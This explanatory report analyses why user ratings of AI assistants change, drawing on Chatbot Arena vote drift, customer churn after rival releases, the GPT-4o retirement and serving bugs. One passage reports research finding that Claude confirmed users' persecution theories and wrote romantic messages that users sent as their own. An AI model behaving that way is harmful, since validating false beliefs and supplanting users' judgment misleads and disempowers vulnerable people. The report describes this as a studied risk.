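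The evidence is stronger against the idea that changes in how companies serve the models explain the rise in harsh judgments. A company can run a fixed model with new hidden instructions or a tighter output limit, and either would probably change how much the model writes. Only eight of the forty models checked had a stable answer length. In comparisons between those eight, harsh judgments rose more slowly than in the full data, but the rise was still many times its standard error. The rise was steeper for open-weight models, whose files anyone can inspect, than for the commercial versions.

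The website's developers changed the code of the voting page 56 times during the study, including eleven large changes. Rejections shifted up or down by about 1.6 points on average around the large changes, and by the same amount around arbitrarily chosen dates. Across all 28 versions of the analysis, the monthly rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points, and every estimate except the one for recurring prompts was statistically significant.

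### Returning voters and newcomers

The rise could still come from a change in who votes, if early enthusiasts gave way to sceptics. Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters by an identifier derived from each vote's network address. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each identifier only with itself. A stricter comparison, of the same identifier on the same pair more than a month apart, gave 2.30 points, although it is based on only 1,292 identifiers and has a standard error of 0.68. If sceptics had simply replaced enthusiasts, both figures would be close to zero.

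Practice on the site may explain part of this. In any given month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections. But adjusting for the number of earlier votes still left 1.50 of the 1.90 points.

Newcomers also became harsher. For each month later that people arrived, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same frozen pair on their first recorded vote. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject it than one in May 2023. First-time voters can't have formed their standards in earlier Arena battles, which suggests that much of the drift originated outside the site. Some may have used ChatGPT or a competitor for months before they arrived.

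Network addresses identify voters imperfectly, which weakens this evidence. Colleagues in one office can share an address, and a regular voter who connects from a new address looks like a newcomer. Later arrivals may also have been more demanding from the start.

A larger gap is that the log doesn't record which other AI models people had used. The average rating of the models on Arena rose steadily over time, with a correlation of 0.99 with the date, so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as press coverage or people's reliance on AI at work, would fit the drift equally well. The votes also can't distinguish a higher threshold for approval from closer scrutiny of the answers.

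The drift may be slower among ordinary users. Arena's voters chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so they probably try new releases sooner than most people. Familiarity may also make people judge a chatbot more favourably. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition came to see a chatbot as more competent and useful over repeated sessions. They kept returning to the same chatbot, whereas Arena's voters saw a succession of anonymous models. A provider whose customers use no other chatbot may therefore see little of the drift found on Arena, or even the reverse.

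### After a strong model in the previous battle

The monthly drift is slow, but a rival's release might also immediately affect anyone who tries the new model. Arena offers a natural test because the site, not the voter, picks the models in each battle. Using 916,214 votes on frozen pairs, Chen and colleagues checked whether voters were more likely to reject both answers if the better model in their previous recorded battle had a higher rating. They compared votes from the same week because the mix of models on the site kept changing.

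Voters did not become harsher when the earlier model was stronger. For every 100 rating points by which it was stronger, the chance of a rejection fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. A 100-point gap means that the stronger model would score about 64% against the weaker one.

The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to +0.07, which rules out all but a very small effect of this kind. Even at the top of that range, meeting a model 400 points stronger, a gap that implies ten-to-one odds, would raise the chance of a rejection by less than 0.3 percentage points. The general drift raises it by several times as much in a month. Comparing each voter only with themselves gave an estimate of −0.25 (standard error 0.09), so voters judged slightly more mildly after meeting a strong model.

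Adaptation-level theory predicts this result, because one more battle barely moves an average of past experience. The result is weak evidence against range-frequency theory, which predicts a sudden drop only after an answer better than any the person remembers. Regular voters have probably met the best models already, so most of the strong models in this test would not have extended the range of quality they remember.

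The arrival of a new top-rated model is a closer test of that prediction, and the evidence is mixed. Rejections on frozen pairs rose 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared on the site in May 2024, but fell 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared a month earlier. There were small increases with two other arrivals, which could easily be chance. The largest increase, 8.7 points in August 2024, coincided with a surge in traffic that may have brought in different voters. If each new top-rated model immediately made people harsher, the increases should be more consistent, although the dates don't show how many voters had tried the new model by then.

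This null result is much weaker evidence about someone who has just spent hours with a rival product. Arena conversations average 1.3 turns, according to Chiang and colleagues, so a typical voter sees one or two answers from the strong model. A user who has worked with a rival all afternoon may have seen fifty, many of them on tasks where their usual assistant had failed. Adaptation-level theory predicts almost no change in the first case and a noticeable one in the second. Consecutive Arena prompts may also be unrelated, whereas the user with the spreadsheet brings a similar formula to both assistants.

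Knowing which model wrote an answer also affects how people rate it. Arena's voters learn the models' names after voting, but the next two models are anonymous again, so voters can't penalize a particular company's answers. A user who returns from a rival knows whose answer they are rating, and may look for the weakness the rival exposed or forgive it out of loyalty. They also know they could have asked the rival instead, while a voter on Arena has to take whichever models the site provides.

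The test could have missed a brief contrast effect even on Arena. The previous recorded battle may have been minutes or weeks earlier, and someone else at the same address may have cast that vote. A model's overall rating is also only a rough guide to how good its answer was in that battle. These problems would all pull the estimate towards zero. The test also leaves out anyone who saw a strong model and never voted again.

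Order affects judgments in other rating tasks. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored the same five items in different orders. The weakest items received lower scores when they came later, and the best item received a somewhat higher one, apparently because workers rated cautiously until they knew the range. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after scoring several highly subjective ones in a row. In both cases people judged a run of similar items on one scale, which resembles an afternoon with a rival's assistant more than a single Arena battle does.

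So a provider has little reason to fear that one short, blind encounter with a better model will lower its ratings. But Chen and colleagues' result does not show that the same is true of customers who knowingly use a rival for their daily work.

### Ratings and the use of rivals

No published study appears to link ratings inside an AI product to measured use of a rival. Two likely reasons are that different companies hold the ratings and the records of use, and that ratings are scarce. If half of the roughly 200 ratings that Nam and colleagues collected had come from developers who also used a competitor's assistant, and approval was near 70%, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 13 points. That is enough to hide the 11-point fall in the earlier example.

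*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports the closest evidence, a survey that drew 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology forums and professional networks. ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another AI chat tool rated it at 2.82. One would expect this large gap if people carry a standard over from a competitor, and the researchers interpret it as a sign that first experiences anchor later judgments.

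But the group that started elsewhere had only 39 people, and some of them may have rated ChatGPT low because they still preferred their first assistant. Trying rival assistants also doesn't seem to be enough on its own to produce such a low score. More than 80% of the active users who gave complete answers used at least two assistants, so many of the satisfied people who began with ChatGPT had probably tried its competitors too.

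The survey also recorded how many models people used. Among 45 Claude users, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude (a rank correlation of −0.39). The correlations for ChatGPT and Gemini were weaker and not statistically significant. Using other models may have raised some people's standards for Claude, but people unhappy with Claude also had a reason to try other models. The survey was taken only once, so it can't establish which came first.

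Comparing average scores across products doesn't help, because the scores depend heavily on who responds. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app-store reviews, Claude had the lowest average rating of the AI apps, 3.19 stars. In Awan and colleagues' survey, it tied with ChatGPT and DeepSeek for the highest score, 3.80 out of 5.

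## Who stays, who leaves and who clicks after a rival release

A rival's release can change the share of ratings that are thumbs-up even if no user's standard changes, because it affects which users stay, what they ask and who clicks to rate.

### When demanding raters leave

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 raters, each of whom rates one answer a week. Of these, 700 are easy to please and give a thumbs-up 90% of the time, while 300 are demanding and give one 50% of the time. A rival then releases a better model. Approval falls to 88% among the easy raters and 40% among the demanding ones, and 200 of the demanding raters leave.

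| | Before the release | After, if nobody leaves | After, with 200 departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy raters | 700 at 90% | 700 at 88% | 700 at 88% |
| Demanding raters | 300 at 50% | 300 at 40% | 100 at 40% |
| Thumbs-up | 780 | 736 | 656 |
| Thumbs-down | 220 | 264 | 144 |
| Thumbs-up share | 78% | 74% | 82% |

The thumbs-up share rises by four percentage points and the number of thumbs-down falls by a third, although both groups have become less satisfied and a fifth of the raters have left. The only warning sign is the drop in the number of ratings, which a holiday week or a page redesign could also cause.

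The 800 people who stay gave 680 thumbs-up in the week before the release, a share of 85%. If their standards had not changed, the departures alone would have raised the share from 78% to 85%. Because they judged more harshly, it rose only to 82%. With about 116 departures instead of 200, the two effects would cancel out and the share would stay at 78%. An unchanged share can therefore hide both lower satisfaction and the loss of more than a tenth of the raters.

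The result depends on who leaves. If 200 easy raters had left instead, the share would have fallen to 70%, about twice the drop that harsher judgment alone would cause. In Thibaut and Kelley's theory, even contented users may leave when something better is available, so a provider can't assume that all those who leave were critics. Demanding users probably have more reason to go, because a stronger model helps most with difficult work.

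Dissatisfied users may leave sooner, though the evidence is indirect. Awan and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it (a rank correlation of 0.18 among 139 users surveyed), and they suggest that less satisfied users had already quit. But people may also come to like a product as they learn to use it.

### How many customers leave, and when

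Losing a fifth of raters within a few months is plausible for a consumer AI product. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied American credit and debit card payments from January 2021 to April 2026. The full data covered 174 million consumers, but the main analysis counted only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million. Of these, about 2.9% were paying for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of paying customers remained after a year. At a constant rate of loss, a provider in that range would lose a fifth of its customers in roughly seven weeks to three and a half months.

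Customers switched providers more often around major model releases. The economists also estimated a model of demand, in which people differed widely in how much they valued AI but much less in which company they preferred. Someone who valued an OpenAI product, for example, also tended to value an Anthropic one. As the companies' models became more capable and more alike, customers increasingly treated them as substitutes. A rival's release can therefore change a provider's customer base quickly.

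The study covers only people who pay for their own subscriptions. Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally don't train on data from business customers, so consumers may matter more for improving models than their share of revenue suggests. But most consumers use free versions, and card data can't show when a free user leaves. Free users have no subscription to cancel, so they may switch more easily than the paying customers in the study, or may add another free assistant.

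Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that card payments also can't show why someone chose a product or how satisfied they were with its answers. People who stop paying by card may return later or pay in another way. The study supports the claim that the set of raters changes around releases, but it can't show whether the people who leave gave more thumbs-down ratings than those who stay.

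YipitData, a market-research firm, used emailed receipts to identify people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. Of the 2,439 people who started with both, 24.7% kept only Claude, 5.0% kept only ChatGPT and about two-thirds kept both. Most of these customers could therefore still rate ChatGPT while using a rival every week.

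A retention rate of 80.4% over six months would mean about 65% over a year, well above the card study's range. YipitData began with everyone who was subscribed on one date, including long-standing customers, who usually cancel less often than new subscribers. The result for dual subscribers could mean that Claude drew them away from ChatGPT, or that they bought Claude because they were already thinking of leaving.

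Other evidence suggests that customers are more loyal, though the figures aren't far from the card study's. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that data from the bank PNC show subscriptions "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. If customers left at a constant rate, that average would mean fewer than one in five remained after a year. But the average may include subscriptions that were still running, which would make it too low.

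A more serious objection is that a rival's release may bring new people to AI instead of taking them from another provider. The University of Maryland describes a study of app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, which found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category and little direct loss among the leading products. A University of Maryland (2026) article adds that the category also grew when Claude rose to the top of the App Store during the QuitGPT campaign. A provider can also lose market share without losing users. In *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, Hale (2026) reports that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users at that point.

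If few people leave, their departure will have little effect on ratings. But someone who installs a rival's app and keeps the old one adds to the category's growth, and may still send the rival half of their questions. New users affect ratings too. Those who come from a competitor may have a higher standard than first-time users, who have no other assistant to compare with.

Software developers can switch even faster, since many can change models by editing a line of code. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. The most-used model typically held first place for only a few months. The ten leading models in late 2025 had accounted for 20% of usage four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. By November 2026, the half-life of an AI model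 was six weeks, according to data from the web-development platform Vercel reported in *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026).

Much of this turnover is customers upgrading to the same company's next model, so it exaggerates movement between companies. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly took usage from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate shift away from other models. Still, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in the year.

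### Users who keep several assistants

Users who stay but also use a rival are harder for a provider to notice than those who cancel. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, weighted to represent the country's AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task.

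Zou asked which assistants people had used in the past month and worked out which one handled most of each person's tasks. Comparing how many people used each product with how many used it for most of their tasks gives a rough idea of how many of its users rely mainly on something else.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users who rely mainly on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | about 32% |
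| Gemini | 77% | 25% | about 67% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | about 79% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | about 88% |

Occasional users ask fewer questions, so they probably make up a smaller share of ratings than of users. Even so, a larger share of ratings for Claude and Copilot than for ChatGPT must come from people who know another assistant better. This alone could give two equally good products different thumbs-up shares. A release would also affect a larger share of the rival's raters if it came from the market leader than if it came from the smaller product.

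The evidence conflicts on whether using several assistants is becoming more common. Egan and colleagues found that paying for more than one was common but had declined as each provider's models became more capable. In *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), the attorney Jonathan Gropper says that advanced users carry several subscriptions and switch between them according to each model's strengths. Both may be right, because advanced users are a minority. The card data would also count only one assistant for someone who pays for one and uses the free versions of two others.

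Businesses also try more models than they rely on. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. A single model still accounted for over 90% of usage at most of those firms, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. If individuals behave the same way, many more people will have seen what a rival can do than its usage figures suggest. Their standards could change even if they use the original product almost as much as before.

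Among the 45 Claude users in Awan and colleagues' survey, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude. Either other models raised their standards or dissatisfied people tried other models, so it's difficult to separate the effect of a rival from the type of person who tries one. Awan and colleagues favour the idea that people who use many models may still be searching for something better. The measured correlation was −0.39, but with so few people, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to −0.1.

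These explanations would affect the ratings differently. If other models raise people's standards, a satisfied Claude user will start giving lower ratings after taking up a rival, and a new release will lower the thumbs-up share among people who stay. If people try rivals because they are already dissatisfied, their ratings will have been low beforehand. A new release then changes where they go, and the thumbs-up share rises once they leave. Both could be true of the same person, since a disappointing month may lead someone to try a competitor whose answers make Claude's seem worse the next month. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need ratings from the same people before and after they took up another assistant.

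Zou's results on trust have the same problem. Of the people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that using Claude leads people to trust it. But people who distrusted Claude may never have started using it, or may have quit early, and either would make trust among its users unusually high.

### When the difficult questions go elsewhere

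People who use several assistants choose which questions each one gets. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of coding tasks, close behind ChatGPT's 39%. Demirer and colleagues found that developers used models near the frontier for programming, while much less capable models dominated role-play and translation. A provider that falls behind may therefore lose programming questions but still get role-play requests.

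To study how people make these choices, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, had ten people aged 23 to 29 keep a diary of their AI use for four days, which produced 129 entries, and then interviewed them. One, a computer science student, used a fast, cheap model to find a pharmacy but the strongest available model for work, because correcting a weaker model's mistakes took too long. This student switched as soon as a new model scored higher on a coding benchmark. If a rival released such a model, the student's old assistant would still get simple questions like the pharmacy search, but no longer the coding work.

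The thumbs-up share rises when an assistant loses the questions whose answers users approve least often, as in the first section's example of programmers and writers. But the share falls if users start to treat the assistant as a backup. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 ratings a week, of which 78% are thumbs-up. The users who gave half of these ratings now ask the rival first and come back only with questions it couldn't answer. They bring back 50 such questions a week and approve 15 of the answers. The other users carry on as before, giving 390 thumbs-up out of 500 ratings. The share drops to 405 out of 550, or 74%. The assistant may even answer some of those 50 questions better than the rival, but users who ask the rival first no longer give it a thumbs-up for questions the rival answers well.

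Some of the people Pyo and colleagues interviewed took one model's work to another. Four did this to check important information, and one liked to paste Claude's answer into ChatGPT and ask for a response, to start a debate between the two. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's reply would then be a rating of its review of Claude's answer. If that answer was already good, ChatGPT would have little to add, which might disappoint a user hoping for a correction.

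Not all difficult work goes to the strongest model. Four participants sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because it already had their background information, and a better answer didn't seem worth the trouble of explaining everything again. The effect of a release on the mix of questions will therefore depend partly on how good the rival is and partly on how much personal context an assistant has accumulated.

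A provider can look for these changes in its own records. If coding questions fall from 30% of ratings to 20%, it can calculate what the thumbs-up share would have been with the old mix. This won't correct for changes within a category. If users take their difficult coding questions to a rival but keep asking the provider's model the easy ones, approval of coding answers rises, and the calculation doesn't adjust for that because it treats all coding questions alike.

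### Who bothers to rate

Even if the same people ask the same questions, a rival's release can change which of them click. The first section's example assumed that dissatisfied users click more often once they know that better answers exist. They might instead click less, because copying the question into the rival's assistant is more useful than reporting the failure. In that example, 10,000 answers normally get 70 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. If half of the dissatisfied raters now go to the rival instead of clicking, thumbs-down fall to 15. The thumbs-up share of ratings then rises from 70% to 82%, while the share of answers rated falls from 1% to 0.85%.

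Three of Pyo and colleagues' participants sometimes blamed a poor answer on their own prompt and tried again. Users who do this presumably give few thumbs-down. If a rival then answers the same prompt correctly, they learn that the prompt was good enough and may start to blame the original assistant. No published study seems to have measured whether this happens more often than users leaving without clicking.

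Anthropic's study of Claude shows how hard it can be to explain a trend in voluntary user feedback. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that they could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, the assistant confirmed users' elaborate theories that someone was persecuting them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages, which people appeared to send word for word.

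Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a sample of 1.5 million ordinary ones. The trend over time comes from a different dataset, the conversations on which users gave feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. In that dataset, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025.

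The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to either model. They say the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more.

Selective rating could produce such a rise on its own. If a fraction f of all conversations have disempowerment potential, and users rate these k times as often as other conversations, their share of the feedback data is

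kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If 1% of all conversations are of this kind (f = 1%) and the people having them are as likely to click as everyone else (k = 1), they make up 1% of rated conversations. If those people become twice as likely to click (k = 2), the share rises to almost 2%, although these conversations are no more common than before. A researcher who sees only rated conversations can't tell this apart from a real doubling in the number of such conversations.

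A change in topics could have a similar effect. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones, and software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations. Suppose the rate is 0.2% for software questions and 2% for everything else. If software falls from 40% to 20% of ratings, the overall rate rises from 1.28% to 1.64%, even though neither group's rate has changed. Software's share could shrink because programmers moved to a rival or to another Anthropic product, because their code worked and they no longer bothered to complain, or because the number of other users grew. The researchers analysed each conversation by itself, so we can't tell from the data which other assistants a rater used.

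Comparing the feedback data with a random sample of each month's conversations would help, because the random sample includes conversations that nobody rated. If disempowerment potential rose in both, the conversations themselves probably changed. If it rose only in the feedback data, the more likely cause is a change in who rated or what they chose to rate.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often when they rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than when they rated the baseline. This held for all three kinds: distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The difference probably explains little of the rise in Claude's overall thumbs-up share over the same period, because such conversations are uncommon. If they grew from 2% to 4% of ratings and their thumbs-up share was 10 points higher than that of other conversations, the overall share would rise by only 0.2 points.

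Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted later told Claude that they regretted sending them and that the words hadn't felt like their own. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared can't reflect that regret. Others acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings of these conversations might reflect a real wish to defer to the assistant, so a user's approval isn't always a mistake.

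A rival's release could give this approval more weight in the ratings. If the users who leave are mainly those who check answers and object to errors, people who come for reassurance will give a larger share of the remaining ratings. The thumbs-up share would then rise, and more of the thumbs-up would go to reassuring answers. Sharma and colleagues' data can't show whether this happened to Claude, but a provider could check whether users who left after a rival's release had given fewer thumbs-up to reassuring answers than users who stayed.

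## When the comparison is with the provider's own earlier model

A provider can also change its users' standard by upgrading its own model, because users judge the new model's answers against those they recently got from the old one.

An upgrade can reach every user on a date the provider knows, whereas a rival's release affects mainly people who try the rival, whenever they try it. Nearly all users who get the upgrade have used the old model, often for hundreds of conversations. Expectation-disconfirmation theory predicts that the upgrade will affect ratings, because people's expectations of their assistant come from its earlier answers. The theory gives little reason to expect a rival to affect them. If the provider withdraws the old model, users can no longer choose it, but the comparison level it helped to form remains, at least until their memory of the model fades.

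Knowing the date of the switch is of limited help if everyone moves on the same day. The model and the comparison then change together, so no group of users experiences only one of the changes.

### GPT-4o and its replacement by GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except possibly the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described the new model as better at writing, coding and health questions, less prone to false statements and less sycophantic. Platformer reports that the company had assumed almost everyone would welcome the upgrade.

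Within hours, users were protesting under the hashtag #keep4o. Fortune (2025) attributed the outcry to GPT-5's persona, which people found colder and harsher, rather than to bugs. But Willison (2025) reproduces a post from 8 August in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the "autoswitcher" had broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". So some people who found GPT-5 worse than GPT-4o that day may have been right about the answers they got, even if GPT-5 was the stronger model.

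In the same post, Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Three days later, he said it was "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work. GPT-4o came back only for paying users, as Windows Central reported in *It Makes Me Uneasy*.

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building routines around them, and found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and objected to GPT-5's manner.

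Part of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% versus 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. A thumbs-down on GPT-5 that week could therefore have been a protest against losing GPT-4o, even if the answer was good.

Wu followed the movement for longer, using a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Because style and quality share a category, these figures can't show how much of the preference was for warmth and how much for better answers.

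It is also unclear whether the newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim on several generations of GPT models and disputes it. If the paper is right, some users may have been missing the older model's familiar manner, which a test of empathy would not measure.

The protesters were a small, self-selected group, and an upgrade can please most users even if it is a clear loss for some. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. In the interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, Altman said ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day.

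Suppose perceived quality, q, is a weighted average of capability and warmth. The old model has a capability of 2.0 and a warmth of 2.5, and the new one has a capability of 3.0 and a warmth of 1.0. Each user's standard is 1 point below the quality they got from the old model, so each user approved 73% of its answers.

| | Task-focused users (80% of ratings) | Warmth-focused users (20% of ratings) |
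|---|---|---|
| Weights on capability and warmth | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Quality of the old model | 2.10 | 2.35 |
| Standard, r | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| Quality of the new model | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| Approval of the new model | 82% | 56% |

The overall thumbs-up share rises from 73% to 77%, so the provider would probably call the upgrade a success, even though approval among a fifth of its raters has fallen by 17 points. The gain may also disappear as task-focused users get used to the new model. Once their standard rises by 0.5, their approval returns to 73%, and if the other users remain disappointed, the overall share falls to 70%. The model would then seem to have deteriorated since its launch, although it hasn't changed.

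OpenAI (2026) said in January that the feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and the company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posting about GPT-4o then passed its August 2025 peak and reached the highest level in Wu's data.

### Complaints about products that had changed

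Users who complain that a model has become worse are sometimes right. In an early case, many enthusiasts believed GPT-4 had declined in the months after its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same prompts to its March and June 2023 versions. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version usually worked through the steps as instructed, while the June version gave only an answer, averaging four characters. But the June version did better on questions that required combining several facts, and GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number test.

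A widely read reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable. The first version of the test used only primes, and the March model tended to guess "prime" while the June model tended to guess "composite". The critics tried composite numbers and found both versions equally poor, but they had left out numbers with small factors, which are the easy ones. The 84% comes from a later test that included those numbers, so both results can be correct.

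The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less for ratings. Even the critics accept that a change in behaviour can break prompts and routines people developed over months. Those people get worse answers until they find new prompts, so their thumbs-down ratings reflect a real fall in q.

Faults in how a company runs a model can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. The first, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The other bugs disrupted how Claude selected words,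 and a few people who wrote in English saw Thai characters in the reply.

Anthropic found the first reports difficult to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, because a fault that affects few answers barely changes the overall thumbs-up share. Suppose a fault cuts approval of the affected answers from 73% to 23%. If it affects 0.8% of answers, the overall share falls by 0.4 points, and a company would need roughly 100,000 ratings from before the fault and as many from after it to rule out chance. If it affects 16%, the share falls by 8 points, and about 250 ratings from each period would be enough.

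The first bug appeared two days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so someone who saw only the rise in complaints about Claude could easily have attributed it to GPT-5's release.

A similar overlap occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, attributes weeks of complaints about its coding tool to three changes in the product:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
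|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Fortune (2026) quotes a user who complained that Anthropic had admitted the problem only on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. By then, users of Claude Code had a real fault to report and a new rival to compare the product with. Their standards may also have changed, even though the faults were documented.

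Complaints about OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, and OpenAI investigated them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large fault.

People had also changed how they used Codex. More sessions had grown so long that the model had to replace the conversation with a summary, and the team's tests confirmed that each summary reduced performance. Users were also connecting more external tools. Changes like these can lower q even when the model and the user's standard stay the same. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found a related effect. Models trained on older prompts lost more often to models trained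 on prompts from the test period, and the gap grew with the number of months between the two sets of prompts.

### Telling a changed model from a changed standard

In a November 2026 Android Authority poll, readers cast more than 60% of over 1,200 votes for the view that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). A fault in Gemini, higher expectations among users, or a change in what people ask could each produce that result. The cases above suggest what other evidence a provider should check.

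| Evidence | If the model changed | If users' standards changed | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | A sudden drop on the date of an update or fault | Usually a gradual decline | Faults can spread slowly, and a major release may change standards quickly |
| Models affected | One model or product | Many models, including frozen ones | A server fault can affect several models |
| Fixed test prompts | Answers change and scores may fall | Answers and scores stay the same | The tests may not cover the fault or what users value |
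| Location | Some servers, platforms or software versions | No link to the servers | Different platforms attract different users |

Fixed prompts give the most direct evidence because they keep the questions the same and remove users from the comparison. In *ChatLog* (2023), ChatGPT's scores on fixed tests changed in steps, notably between March and April and between June and July, as we would expect if OpenAI had replaced the model at those times. By contrast, the drift on Chatbot Arena was gradual and affected almost every frozen model.

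*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing versions prompt by prompt, which makes small drops easier to detect. Suppose two versions answer the same 10,000 prompts. Only the old version is correct on 550 of them and only the new one on 450, so accuracy has fallen by one percentage point. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either, and a split at least this uneven against the new version would occur about once in a thousand tests. A company that compared only the overall scores, both near 50%, and treated them as independent would put that chance at about 8% and might dismiss the drop as noise.

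Outsiders can run fixed prompts too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services through which developers use models. Over more than four months, the researchers identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. So even a model with public weights stays the same only if the company running it doesn't change its serving software or settings. Their method compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which many services don't reveal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method that needs only the model's output. Both methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether users would find it worse.

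Unchanged test scores are weaker evidence than changed ones. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults of 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In 2026, several weeks of internal testing found no problem with the instruction to keep answers short, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. That year's changes affected Claude Code but not the API, so an outsider who tested Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong. A test of coding or mathematics would also have missed what many people valued in GPT-4o.

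Recording which server produced each response is useful because users rarely know this and so can't adjust their standards to it. If ratings fall on one group of servers but hold steady on another that serves similar users and requests, a rival's release is an unlikely cause. OpenAI's Codex team changed its feedback tool to link each report to the hardware involved, and examined whether hardware, software version, time of day or subscription plan helped predict which users came back.

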